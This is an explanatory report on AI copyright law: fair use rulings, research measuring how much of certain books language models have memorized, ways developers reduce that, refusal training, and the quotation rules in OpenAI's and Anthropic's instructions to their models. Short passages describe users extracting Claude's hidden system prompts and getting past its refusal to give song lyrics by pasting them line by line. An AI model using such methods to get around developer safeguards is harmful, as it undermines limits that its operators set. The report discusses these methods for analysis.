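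The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular because any unlicensed use costs the owner a license fee. If that loss counted, the fourth factor would favor the owner in every case. Alsup had rejected the same argument.

Chhabria took the third kind of harm, market dilution, much more seriously. A model trained on novels can help people write new novels very quickly, and even if none of these copies a sentence, together they may take sales from human authors. Chhabria worried less about famous writers, whose readers will probably keep buying their books, than about unknown authors, who might never be noticed among thousands of machine-written competitors. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren understated the problem, since one person with a language model can produce far more books than a class of children.

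He acknowledged that dilution had "never made a difference in a case before". Fair use cases usually compare one original with one later work, but a language model has the "potential to flood the market with competing works". He wrote that, on this theory, developers will generally have to pay for the books they train on.

Meta won anyway, because the authors had hardly raised dilution and offered no real evidence of it. Chhabria said he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. His decision covers only thirteen authors, and another author could sue with sales figures as evidence. He also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. File-sharing software often uploads pieces of a file to other users as it downloads.

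The two opinions differ on how much harm a developer can prevent by blocking regurgitation. Under Alsup's reasoning, a model that never reproduces protected text does no harm that copyright law recognizes. Chhabria reasoned that such a model could still dilute the market for the original works, which may be a much larger harm than regurgitation.

### Official credit for safeguards

The US Copyright Office had taken up both ideas a month earlier, in its May 2025 report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. Drawing on *Google Books*, the report concludes that the third factor may weigh less heavily against a developer if there are effective limits on the model's ability to output protected material from its training data. This is the clearest official statement that safeguards on output can help excuse copying done for training.

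But the report also treats market dilution as a harm under the fourth factor, along with lost sales and lost license fees. The Office therefore lets blocking copies count somewhat in developers' favor, but warns that text may count against them even if it copies nothing. The limits must also be "effective" to help developers, and the report does not specify what failure rate would qualify. The report is advisory and does not bind courts.

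Peter Henderson, Xuechen Li and colleagues, including Lemley, had proposed a more systematic approach in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023). They argued that fair use does not automatically protect a language model, because the defense may fail for outputs that resemble protected works and affect their market. They therefore said developers should use technical measures to keep their models within fair use. The measures they considered include filtering training data and outputs, tracing outputs back to the training examples that influenced them, limiting how much any one document can affect the weights, and training on human feedback.

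Henderson and colleagues also pointed out that these tools don't measure similarity the way courts do. A filter can count how many consecutive words match a book, but a judge decides whether two works are substantially similar, and that similarity can lie in a close paraphrase, a distinctive character or a sequence of scenes. Copying a short passage may infringe if it is the most valuable part of the work, while a long quotation in a critical review may be lawful. A developer could therefore pass every word-matching test and still lose in court, or block a great deal of text that users may lawfully have.

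They proposed that law and technology develop together. Researchers would build safeguards that come closer to the legal tests, and lawmakers might in return offer a safe harbor, which would protect developers who use strong safeguards from liability. Developers would then know what level of effort would earn that protection, but the rule would be hard to write. Naming a particular type of filter would give developers little reason to invent a better one, while requiring only "reasonable" safeguards would leave them guessing again about what a judge might accept.

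Courts have so far credited safeguards case by case, and only after years of litigation. Under *Google Books*, limits on output help a developer's fair use defense, but the decision doesn't settle whether to block copied text at fifteen words or a hundred, or whether one failure in a thousand requests is too many.

### Should a judge consider outputs at all?

On September 1, 2026, the federal government sided with OpenAI in the New York litigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that judges must assess each use of a work separately, and that training is a separate use from generating an answer. It argues that training can't replace the original work because it reveals nothing to the public, and that any harm from later outputs is "simply not relevant" to whether the training was fair.

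The statement accepts that an output that reconstructs a protected work may not be transformative, and that courts can judge such outputs case by case. But it argues that a "tiny sliver" of these outputs would not justify a remedy that threatened training or a model's other outputs.

If Judge Sidney Stein followed that argument strictly, a developer with no safeguards would have the same fair use defense for its training copies as one with excellent safeguards. Safeguards would help only against separate claims over particular outputs, where the plaintiff would have to show that the model had reproduced a protected work.

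OpenAI's brief, filed three days later, separates the uses less strictly. In a footnote, OpenAI agrees with the government that a claim over any particular output would need its own analysis. Yet it repeatedly cites its safeguards and the rarity of regurgitation to argue that the training was fair. The two positions are compatible if the safeguards are evidence of what OpenAI was trying to build. Still, a defendant that uses its model's outputs to justify training can't easily object when the plaintiff cites outputs that copy protected text.

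*Google Books* gives some support to each side. As the Justice Department notes, the court separately analyzed the search function, the snippets and the copies that Google gave to libraries, and approved all three. But when Leval judged how much Google had taken, he also considered what the public could see, and Alsup mentioned Anthropic's filter in a ruling about training. Judges seem to find it hard to assess copying without also considering the output.

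The Justice Department also attacks Chhabria's dilution theory. It argues that outputs that compete with human writing do no relevant harm unless they are substantially similar to a protected work, because nobody owns a genre. It points out that Joan Didion taught herself to write by typing out Hemingway's stories, and says that under Chhabria's logic she would have owed him money every time she published. Chhabria's objection to the schoolchildren comparison applies here too, since Didion was one writer and could not flood the market. But scale alone doesn't explain why competition that is lawful from one writer becomes a copyright harm when it comes from many, and neither Chhabria nor the Copyright Office has fully explained it.

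The statement gives the Copyright Office's support for dilution little weight, and it does not bind Stein either.

### When no protected text comes out

A developer can lose a copyright case without reproducing anything, as Ross Intelligence did against Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions whose editors write short summaries of legal points, called headnotes. Ross, a startup, wanted to build a competing search engine. Its contractors used thousands of headnotes to write practice questions and paired the questions with passages from court decisions. Ross then trained its system on the results.

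Ross's system never showed users a headnote. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that it returned only passages from court decisions, which nobody owns. It was not generative AI, so it could not paraphrase a headnote either. Ross therefore kept protected text from users as well as the best possible output filter would.

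On September 29, 2026, the appeals court in Philadelphia held that Ross's use was not fair. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, emphasized that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had run advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms had switched. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Training on the headnotes without displaying them did not make the use fair.

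This reasoning should not be applied directly to chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test its reasoning in those cases soon. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross competed more directly with the plaintiff than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do with the plaintiffs suing them. A chatbot that answers questions about physics, edits emails and occasionally writes a story is a less obvious replacement for a novel than one legal search engine is for another. The comparison is closer for a product built to do the same job as the works it trained on, such as a news summary service trained on a newspaper's archive.

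*Ross* and *Kadrey* both weaken the incentive to block quotations, because an output filter does not prevent the harm at issue in either case. In *Ross* the harm came from a rival product, and in Chhabria's theory it comes from a mass of new books. Suppose a romance writer loses five sales a year to readers who get her text from a chatbot, and a thousand to new romances that people wrote with the chatbot's help. A perfect filter would save the five sales. That would eliminate the harm if a judge counted only copying, but if the judge also counted dilution, the harm would fall only from 1,005 lost sales to 1,000, which would barely change the developer's position under the fourth factor.

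The filter would still be worth having. Regurgitation is much easier to prove than dilution, because a plaintiff can show a judge the output next to the book. To prove dilution, an author has to show that sales fell because of machine-written books rather than changing tastes or a competitor's bestseller. The Kadrey plaintiffs failed to do that. Meta might have lost if its model had reproduced whole chapters, since the plaintiffs would have had direct evidence of a substitute for their books.

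A developer worried about market dilution has few technical options. It could train its model to refuse requests for new romance novels, or to avoid writing at book length, but such writing usually infringes nobody's copyright, and many users want help with it. Paying the authors whose books it trained on would be more direct, and Chhabria expected that most developers would have to do so.

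## What models store, and how training reduces it

Judge Chhabria accepted in *Kadrey* that nobody could get more than fifty words of the plaintiffs' books out of Llama. Yet researchers who ran a Llama model on their own computers found that it had memorized nearly a third of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Both findings can be true, because a model can store a lot of text that users are unlikely to get out of it.

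### Measuring stored text

Open-weight models suit this research because anyone running one can see the probability it gives to every possible next token, without an output filter. Researchers split a passage of training text into a prefix, which they supply, and a suffix, which the model would have to produce. They run the passage through the model once, look up the probability of each correct suffix token, and multiply these probabilities. The result is the chance that the model would produce the suffix word for word from that prefix, which they can calculate without prompting the model thousands of times.

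In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues did this for 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest by hand, including works by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. They split each 100-token passage into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, starting a new passage every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* took about 27,000 tests. They counted a suffix as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

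Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books each of three models would continue word for word, at three levels of probability. All three models' training data included Books3, which contains both books. One of the two, *Sandman Slim*, is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

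| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
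| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Results for most of the 200 books were similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and each Llama generation from 1 to 3 memorized more than the one before. Models of similar size also differed a great deal. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while comparable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba memorized 4% and 6%.

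In these tests, the model is given real text from the book every time and has to produce only the next fifty tokens, or about forty words. It could do well on them without producing a page on its own. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B could do so, the researchers gave it "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step and returns the same result every time. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. The model generated all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

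The results also depend on how much of the book the researcher supplies. Tests with 50-token prefixes found that the same model had memorized about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, while tests with 800-token prefixes found almost 80%. A low score can mean that the prompt was too short.

### False alarms and misses

A language model can also complete a sentence correctly because the sentence is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing the open-weight model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some from entries dated after its training ended. When asked for ten tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was due to predictable text. At fifty tokens, the rates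 were 0.74% and 0.04%. A plaintiff's list of eight-word matches is weak evidence of memorization unless an expert has made this kind of comparison.

They then compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel. The later book shows how predictable the author's style is, so a passage from the older book is probably memorized if the model predicts it better than any passage in the later one. Before the comparison, they removed old quotations from the prequel, which repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

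But the thresholds were as low as one in 10²⁷. Even at the highest threshold, one in 10²¹, someone sending a thousand prompts a second would need about seven times the age of the universe to be fairly sure of seeing the passage. Within 100,000 tries, a user could expect to get only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The researchers propose calling text "extractable" only if someone could realistically get the model to produce it.

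Exact matching undercounts memorized text because it rejects a passage if even one comma differs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to five token changes in a fifty-token suffix. For *The Great Gatsby*, this found 1,606 more extractable passages in Llama 2 70B, four-fifths of which the model would never have produced exactly. In one typical case, the only difference was a space after a dash. A difference in spacing would not excuse copying in court, so exact matching understates how much legally relevant text a model can reproduce.

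### When stored text is a legal copy

Under US law, a copy has to be "fixed", and the weights of a finished model are certainly stable enough to qualify. It is unclear whether the weights contain a book or whether the model creates the text afresh when someone prompts it. Lemley and Cooper argue that US courts will probably look at how hard the text is to extract.

Researchers who tried to extract books from Llama 3.1 70B argue that the model probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, because a prompt of a few words makes it reproduce the whole book every time. In that case, they say, the weights work much like a compressed file or a set of stored instructions. They think the same model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any useful legal sense, because they could not extract that book.

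The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. For these works, they compare the model to *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as the player reaches them. A court would be unlikely to say that the game already contains every planet it might generate. They say the weights similarly hold ingredients for the passage, and the copy is created when the model outputs it. If one matching output in a thousand counted as stored, the other 999 would seem to count too, and a single model would "contain" more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

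They object that the passage from the book may come out once in a thousand tries, while each of the other outputs has a chance of one in a hundred million. The passage is then 100,000 times likelier than any other output, which is hard to explain unless the model stored it during training. Beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuation, might also find it on the first attempt. Whether a text is "straightforward" to extract can therefore depend on which decoding method the plaintiff's expert uses.

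Cooper and Grimmelmann had concluded that the chance of reproducing a work must be high enough to rule out coincidence. They had also considered a much stricter reading, in which any chance above zero is enough because the statute requires only that a work "can" be reproduced. Under that reading, even a machine choosing words at random would qualify, since it has some chance of producing any book. The standard they chose is still far easier to meet than Lemley and Cooper's. Under it, a court could find that Llama 3.1 70B holds two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. A court that asked what a person could get in 100,000 tries would find an eighth, and Lemley and Cooper would probably require far fewer tries than that.

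Lemley and Cooper think the outcome they predict would be bad policy, partly because whether a model legally contains a copy would change with research. A model with unchanged weights might contain no copy of a novel, in the legal sense, in January and contain one in June because somebody has published a better extraction method.

The test is also harsher on open-weight models than on closed ones, though they see no reason to think open models do more harm. OpenAI keeps its weights on its own servers, while people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from one popular site about 105,000 times in May 2025. Under the test, each download would be another copy of *Harry Potter*. Statutory damages are set per book, so they would not grow with the downloads, but a publisher could ask for its actual losses instead, or for an order to stop distribution.

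A developer also can't easily find out which books it needs to license. The 2025 study used the equivalent of more than a year of computing time on a single graphics processor to test 0.1% of Books3, which was itself a small part of Llama's training data. To sue as a class, authors generally have to show that they share legal and factual issues, but a model may have memorized one author's book and not another's, and memorization may differ even between two books by Coates.

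Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule that covers only text that reaches people, although they doubt Congress could be trusted to write it. Their rule would remove the threat to developers whose models never output the text they store. It would suit J. K. Rowling less, because Meta could publish weights that reproduce her whole novel and she would have to look for infringing outputs on other people's computers.

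### Removing duplicates

Developers can most reliably reduce this legal risk by training models that store less protected text. Repetition is the best-known cause of memorization, so developers start by removing duplicates from the training data.

OpenAI describes three stages of deduplication in its September 2026 brief. It began with exact deduplication, which removes extra copies of identical passages. It then added "fuzzy" deduplication, which also catches nearly identical passages. For later models, it looked for repeated phrases inside otherwise different documents, such as a paragraph that many reviewers quote from the same book.

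Exact deduplication, which removes only identical files, would miss different editions of the same book. The copy of *Harry Potter* in Books3 has British spelling, but the book that Llama 3.1 70B generated had American spelling, so the training data probably contained an American edition too. Fuzzy deduplication could match the two editions, but it would miss a fan site that quotes three paragraphs among its own commentary. To find those quotations, the developer has to search for repeated phrases.

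Searching trillions of words for near matches takes a lot of computing, and the developer has to choose the minimum length of repeated phrase to remove. If the minimum is too short, the program will cut idioms, standard legal wording and quotations that a review needs to make sense, but if it is too long, famous lines will stay in.

Some repetition will remain even when whole books are left out of training. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet in the 2025 study the model could complete four short passages from Coates's book. Those passages appear to be famous quotations from other sources, including the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

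OpenAI gives no figure for how much deduplication alone reduced memorization in its models. It has an interest in presenting its safeguards as thorough, and outsiders can't replicate its work without the training data.

### Changing the training procedure

OpenAI also says it avoids training on the same excerpt again until it has used the whole training set. If a program drew a million excerpts at random from a set of a million, putting each one back after use, it would miss about 37% of them and use about 26% at least twice. Working through a shuffled set uses each excerpt exactly once and takes almost no extra computation.

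Models can memorize passages that are repeated often in training. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), researchers trained models of up to eight billion weights on public-domain books and repeated some passages up to 128 times. The largest model could then continue most of those passages almost perfectly for 500 tokens. OpenAI's rule controls the order of training but does not by itself limit the number of passes through the data. It also does nothing about duplicates that deduplication missed, so if 300 web pages quote the same paragraph, the model still trains on it 300 times in a single pass.

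Another measure is regularization, which adjusts training so that a model relies less on peculiarities of individual examples. OpenAI uses two standard forms. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so the model can't depend on a few particular connections to recall a phrase. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, so only patterns that recur in the data have a strong effect on the weights.

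Both methods work best against text that appears rarely in the training data. A paragraph that hundreds of websites quote appears often, as a rule of grammar does, so weight decay will preserve both. A developer could strengthen the regularization, but too much also stops the model from learning things its users want, such as uncommon facts and names.

These measures have not removed all protected text from OpenAI's models, since the authors' expert extracted a 1,899-word passage from *A Game of Thrones*. Nobody can say how much more he would have found without the measures unless they can test a version of the same model trained without them.

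### Skipping some of the words

The goldfish loss directly targets verbatim memorization. A model's loss is the prediction error that training reduces, and normally every token counts toward it. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) proposed leaving some tokens out of the calculation. The model still uses them as context for later tokens, but it isn't trained to predict them. When it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each omitted token from its general knowledge of English, and one wrong prediction can make the rest of the output diverge from the original.

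The effect grows with the length of the passage. Suppose a goldfish model has memorized a passage in which training skipped every third token, and it predicts each trained token with 99.9% probability and each skipped token with 95%. It would reproduce sixteen tokens in a row 75.3% of the time, compared with 98.4% for a model trained normally. Over 256 tokens, the figures are about 1% and 77%.

The program decides whether to skip each token based on the words just before it, so it skips the same tokens whenever the passage appears. If it chose at random each time, a model that saw a passage ten times would probably learn on one pass a token that was skipped on another.

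Two tests from 2025 suggest this works well. *Positional Fragility* repeated its experiment with about 2% of tokens skipped. It scored the overlap between the model's continuation and the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The normally trained eight-billion-weight model scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 repetitions, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. (Unrelated English texts also score above zero because they share common words.) The goldfish models did about as well as the others on standard tasks, so the loss in ability appears to be small.

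In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers further trained far larger models, with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles. When they skipped about half of the tokens, exact recall fell to roughly the level for articles outside the experiment. Recall rose slightly in the 405-billion model, probably because it had already learned the skipped words from Wikipedia during its original training. The method prevents new memorization but doesn't remove text the model has already memorized.

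That second test counted only exact matches, which favors a method designed to break them. A model that reproduced a page with every twentieth word changed would pass, though a court might well find the page infringing. The first test's overlap score is better evidence because it would detect this kind of copying.

Differences between editions are likely to weaken this method too. If "mum" becomes "mom", the program may skip different words in the next line, and the model can learn the words skipped in the British edition from the American one. A developer would therefore still need fuzzy deduplication. The method also treats a novel the same as a text that users want exactly, such as a Bible verse or a statute, unless the developer exempts such texts. OpenAI does not list the goldfish loss among its measures.

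### Unlearning

All of these methods have to be applied before or during training. A developer that discovers a memorized book afterwards could try unlearning, which means adjusting the finished weights to remove the book. Unlearning would be the obvious response to a ruling like the one in Munich, which treated nine songs in the weights as infringing copies.

Lemley and Cooper say that completely removing a memorized passage from a model is very difficult and perhaps impossible. A computer can delete a file because it records where each file is stored, but researchers generally can't locate the weights that encode a particular passage. Changing weights to suppress the passage may also make the model worse at other tasks.

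Unlearning is also hard to verify. A developer can show that the usual prompts no longer produce a book, but the text may still be in the model. Lemley and Cooper point to 2026 experiments in which further training on some books caused models to reproduce other books they had trained on earlier. A customer who adapts a model to a new purpose might therefore restore a novel that the developer believed had been removed.

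Retraining from scratch without the book is more reliable, but it means repeating the most expensive step in building a model. Even then, the new model could learn the book's best-known passages from reviews and fan sites.

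## Training models to refuse, and written limits on quotation

Developers can't reliably remove a memorized song or book from a finished model, so they also train models to decline requests for protected text and offer something else. This refusal training leaves the text in the model's weights. Companies also write down what their models should decline, as OpenAI does in a public document called the Model Spec. Anthropic puts some of its rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation.

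### How a model learns to decline

A model fresh from pretraining doesn't answer requests. It continues text, so after "Please give me the lyrics to 'Roar'" it might produce the song, or another fan's request for a different song, since web pages contain both. Further training turns it into a chatbot. The usual method for teaching it to refuse has five steps:

1. Staff collect example requests. Some ask for protected text, such as the lyrics of a recent song or the next page of a novel. Others look similar but are harmless, such as a request for a Keats ode or for the plot of the same novel.
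2. They write the answer they would prefer to each request. For the recent song, the model might decline and then summarize the lyrics, quote a few words or name a licensed lyrics site. For Keats, it should give the whole poem.
3. They train the model on these pairs. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, except that the text to predict is the preferred answer.
4. The model answers new requests several times each, and people or another model score the answers. Further training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and the low-scoring kinds less likely.
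5. They test the model on requests that it did not train on.

Nobody can write a training example for every song, so the model has to generalize from a few examples. It has to infer from the title that "Roar" is recent and probably protected, and that "Ode to a Nightingale" is not. This is easy for famous works but much harder for an obscure poem that a user quotes without naming the poet.

The test needs two scores, one for refusing requests for protected text and one for answering harmless requests. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 requests for protected lyrics and 1,000 harmless requests about songs and poems. One model refuses 990 of the first group and answers 950 of the second. Another refuses all 2,000. The second model has the better refusal rate on protected lyrics, but it also refuses every harmless request, including any for public-domain poems such as those by Keats.

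Refusal training can also leave memorized text easy to extract. Suppose a model asked for a song's lyrics used to begin with the first line 95% of the time, and after training does so 1% of the time and otherwise apologizes. Given the first verse, the second may still be almost as probable as before, so a user who pastes the first verse and asks the model to continue might get the rest. Developers can add such prompts to their training examples, but users will keep inventing new ones.

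### OpenAI's account of its own training

In its September 2026 brief in the *Authors Guild* case, OpenAI describes "copyright-specific post-training" meant to stop its models from regurgitating anything they have memorized. OpenAI says this was one of the earliest uses of the training techniques it developed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that it improved the method throughout 2023 and 2024.

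The brief does not describe the example requests, the preferred answers or the scoring. It cites OpenAI's internal evaluations, which, according to the brief, showed that the techniques were "enormously successful" at training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content. It gives no refusal rate, number of test requests or comparison between models. OpenAI blacked out parts of the public version, such as testimony by the authors, but nothing in this passage. Any figures would have to be in the separate statement of facts that the brief cites for support.

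OpenAI says it aims to prevent regurgitation, but the success it reports is in refusing requests. A model could refuse every request for lyrics in a test and still insert a memorized verse into a song that a user asked it to write. The brief also doesn't include a rate of wrongful refusals, though a court weighing fair use has little reason to ask for one.

### The Model Spec

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, though it acknowledges that they don't yet do so fully. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) has a section called "Respect creators and their rights". Its one-sentence rule requires the model to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property "while striving to be helpful to users".

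Two examples follow. In the first, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the approved answer declines to give "the full lyrics" and offers an analysis of the song's themes. In the second, a user links to a paywalled news article, and the approved answer declines to get around the paywall and asks what the user wants to know. There is no word limit and no example about novels, poems or short quotations, so the model has to infer how to answer those requests from one sentence and two examples.

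OpenAI gives each instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority, and this one has the highest, "root". Neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override a root rule. The ban on instructions for making chemical weapons is also at the root level, while the ban on erotica is one level lower, so OpenAI can relax it for particular products. OpenAI reserves the root level mostly for rules against catastrophic risk, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority itself. One of the document's three main goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

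The first Model Spec, from May 2024, used the same two examples. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the two are very different. He found the full lyrics to the *Ghostbusters* theme on Genius within five seconds, whereas a paywall exists to keep readers out. He is right that refusing to print a lyric keeps nothing secret, but Genius pays the music publishers for a license.

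OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. This suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI still wants roughly the same answer to a request for lyrics.

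### Claude's published rule

A company can change a system prompt in a day, without retraining the model. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), the software writer Drew Breunig calls some of the instructions in Claude's prompt "hot fixes" for habits that training has not removed. His example is an instruction to avoid the word "honestly". He suggests that either the habit was hard to train away or somebody reported it too late.

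On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 with a new paragraph on protected text. The rule in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) bars Claude from repeating any part of a song lyric, a poem, or a passage from a book or article. The paragraph is far more specific than OpenAI's sentence:

- The ban covers a song's last lines, its chorus or hook, and a melody written out note by note.
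- Users can't get around the ban by entering a song line by line and claiming to have written it.
- After one refusal, Claude goes on refusing smaller or rephrased versions of the same request until the conversation ends, and offers a description or analysis instead.
- Claude may reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929. It relies on what it knows about the date, not on what the user tells it, and declines if it is unsure.

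In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared a system prompt to a warning sign, which suggests that somebody once did what it warns against. By that logic, users had probably been getting lyrics out of Claude by pasting a song line by line, or by asking for the chorus after it refused the whole song.

Taken literally, the rule is stricter than US law. US copyright in songs published in 1929 or 1930 has expired, so anyone may print the words of "Singin' in the Rain" (1929), but the song is too recent for the rule's exception for old works. That exception also mentions only lyrics and poems, so the rule still bans passages from old books such as *Pride and Prejudice*. Anthropic presumably did not intend this, and Claude may well quote Austen anyway, since models don't follow every instruction literally.

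The published prompt applies to Claude's website and phone apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its products for programming and office work. A business that builds its own product on the model writes its own prompt, so the lyrics rule has no effect in that product unless Anthropic has also trained it into the model or enforces it by other means.

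### Fifteen words from a web page

When Claude searches the web, the text of the pages it finds goes into the conversation, and Claude can copy that text even if it never memorized it. The software also records where each passage came from, so it can show the user a link.

Anthropic does not publish its separate instructions for search. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt and got the reply that the model also receives other blocks of instructions, including guidelines on web search and citation. People regularly get Claude to output these blocks and post the results. These copies may contain errors, because a model can reproduce its instructions inaccurately and people who summarize them can add mistakes.

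A copy of Claude's system prompt that leaked in May 2025 barred the model from directly quoting song lyrics or lengthy excerpts from any source, according to HOLO's *Leaked System Prompt Shows How Anthropic Guides Its LLM* (2025). The prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was stricter about statements that cite a search result. The copy posted as *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* requires Claude to put those statements in its own words, and "even short phrases from sources must be reworded". Under the same instructions, a citation is not permission to reproduce the original text.

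By June 2026, Claude's written limits on quotation included a word count. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* reports that Claude had to keep quotations from every source under 15 words and never reproduce lyrics, poems or full paragraphs. BestHub's *Best Practices for Building Long‑Running Claude Fable 5 Agents* adds that Claude could quote each source only once and that the prompt called breaches a "severe violation". BestHub gives the limit as 15 characters, probably by mistake, since that is only two or three English words.

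The copies are better evidence that Anthropic has restricted quotation since at least May 2025 than of how the limit changed. The 2025 instruction prohibits quotation in statements with citations attached, and the 2026 copy sets a fifteen-word limit. One prompt can contain both the 2025 instruction and a general word limit, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic relaxed its rule.

These search rules allow more quotation than the published rule of September 2026, which covers passages from articles "in part" and does not distinguish between memorized and retrieved text. If Fable 5.1's search instructions still allow fifteen words, a user who asks for a sentence from a newspaper article might get part of it with search on and none of it with search off. That difference makes some sense, because a quotation from a page Claude has just fetched comes with a link the reader can check, while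 a quotation from memory has no source attached and may be slightly wrong.

### Why the rules are simpler than the law

No number of words is always safe to quote under US law, because judges weigh four fair use factors, none of which is a word count. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a magazine had infringed by printing about 300 words of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, because they were the heart of the book and readers were about to pay for them. In *Google Books*, by contrast, fair use covered a search tool that could reveal thousands of words of a book.

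A chatbot can't assess most of those factors. It can't determine whether the person asking for a verse is writing a review or printing a songbook, and it has no sales figures. A fifteen-word limit is much easier to apply, though language models sometimes miscount. Engineers can also check automatically whether a model keeps to a word limit, which they can't do with an instruction to quote fairly. A short limit keeps the company well away from cases that a court might find difficult.

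Length is nevertheless a poor substitute for the four fair-use factors. A fifteen-word limit would let a model reproduce an entire haiku or some entire choruses, which is presumably why Anthropic has a separate ban on reproducing poems and lyrics. For an ordinary article, the limit can be too strict. A reader who wants to know exactly what a minister promised, or how a judge defined a term, may need a thirty-word quotation. A rule that applies to every source also restricts quotation from federal court rulings, whose text US copyright law doesn't protect.

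A paraphrase is usually safer in court than a quotation, but making a model reword everything can introduce errors, as in Gemini's summary of the dolphin story.

A model may also follow a fixed number too literally. Breunig noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt replaced the older advice on how many searches to run for each kind of question with an instruction to use as many as needed and no more, and he suspects this had happened with the older numbers. A model that treats a fifteen-word quotation limit the same way will cut a sixteen-word sentence short even if no publisher would object to it.

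Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's current methods overkill in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing, "Yelling about copyright all the time has higher costs than Anthropic realizes". He presents this as a guess and does not measure the costs. BestHub estimates that the rules on search and copyright took up about 9% of the Fable 5 prompt.

### One song, three requests

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT and Claude for the chorus of Katy Perry's "Roar", then asks for one line of it to analyze, and then pastes in the whole lyric and asks for a Spanish translation.

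Claude should refuse to reproduce a song's chorus, since Anthropic's rule explicitly includes choruses. ChatGPT probably should too, but this is less certain because the Model Spec's example concerns full lyrics. The chorus is also the part of a song that most people would recognize, which counts against copying it under the third fair use factor.

A user who has just been refused a song's chorus asks for one line to analyze. Quoting a line to comment on it is close to the standard example of fair use, since section 107 lists criticism and comment among its example purposes. Nothing in the Model Spec rules it out, and the approved answer to a request for lyrics offers an analysis. Claude should refuse to quote even one line, because its rule covers any part of a song and the request is a narrower version of the one it just refused. Claude can still discuss what the line means, and the user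 can look it up.

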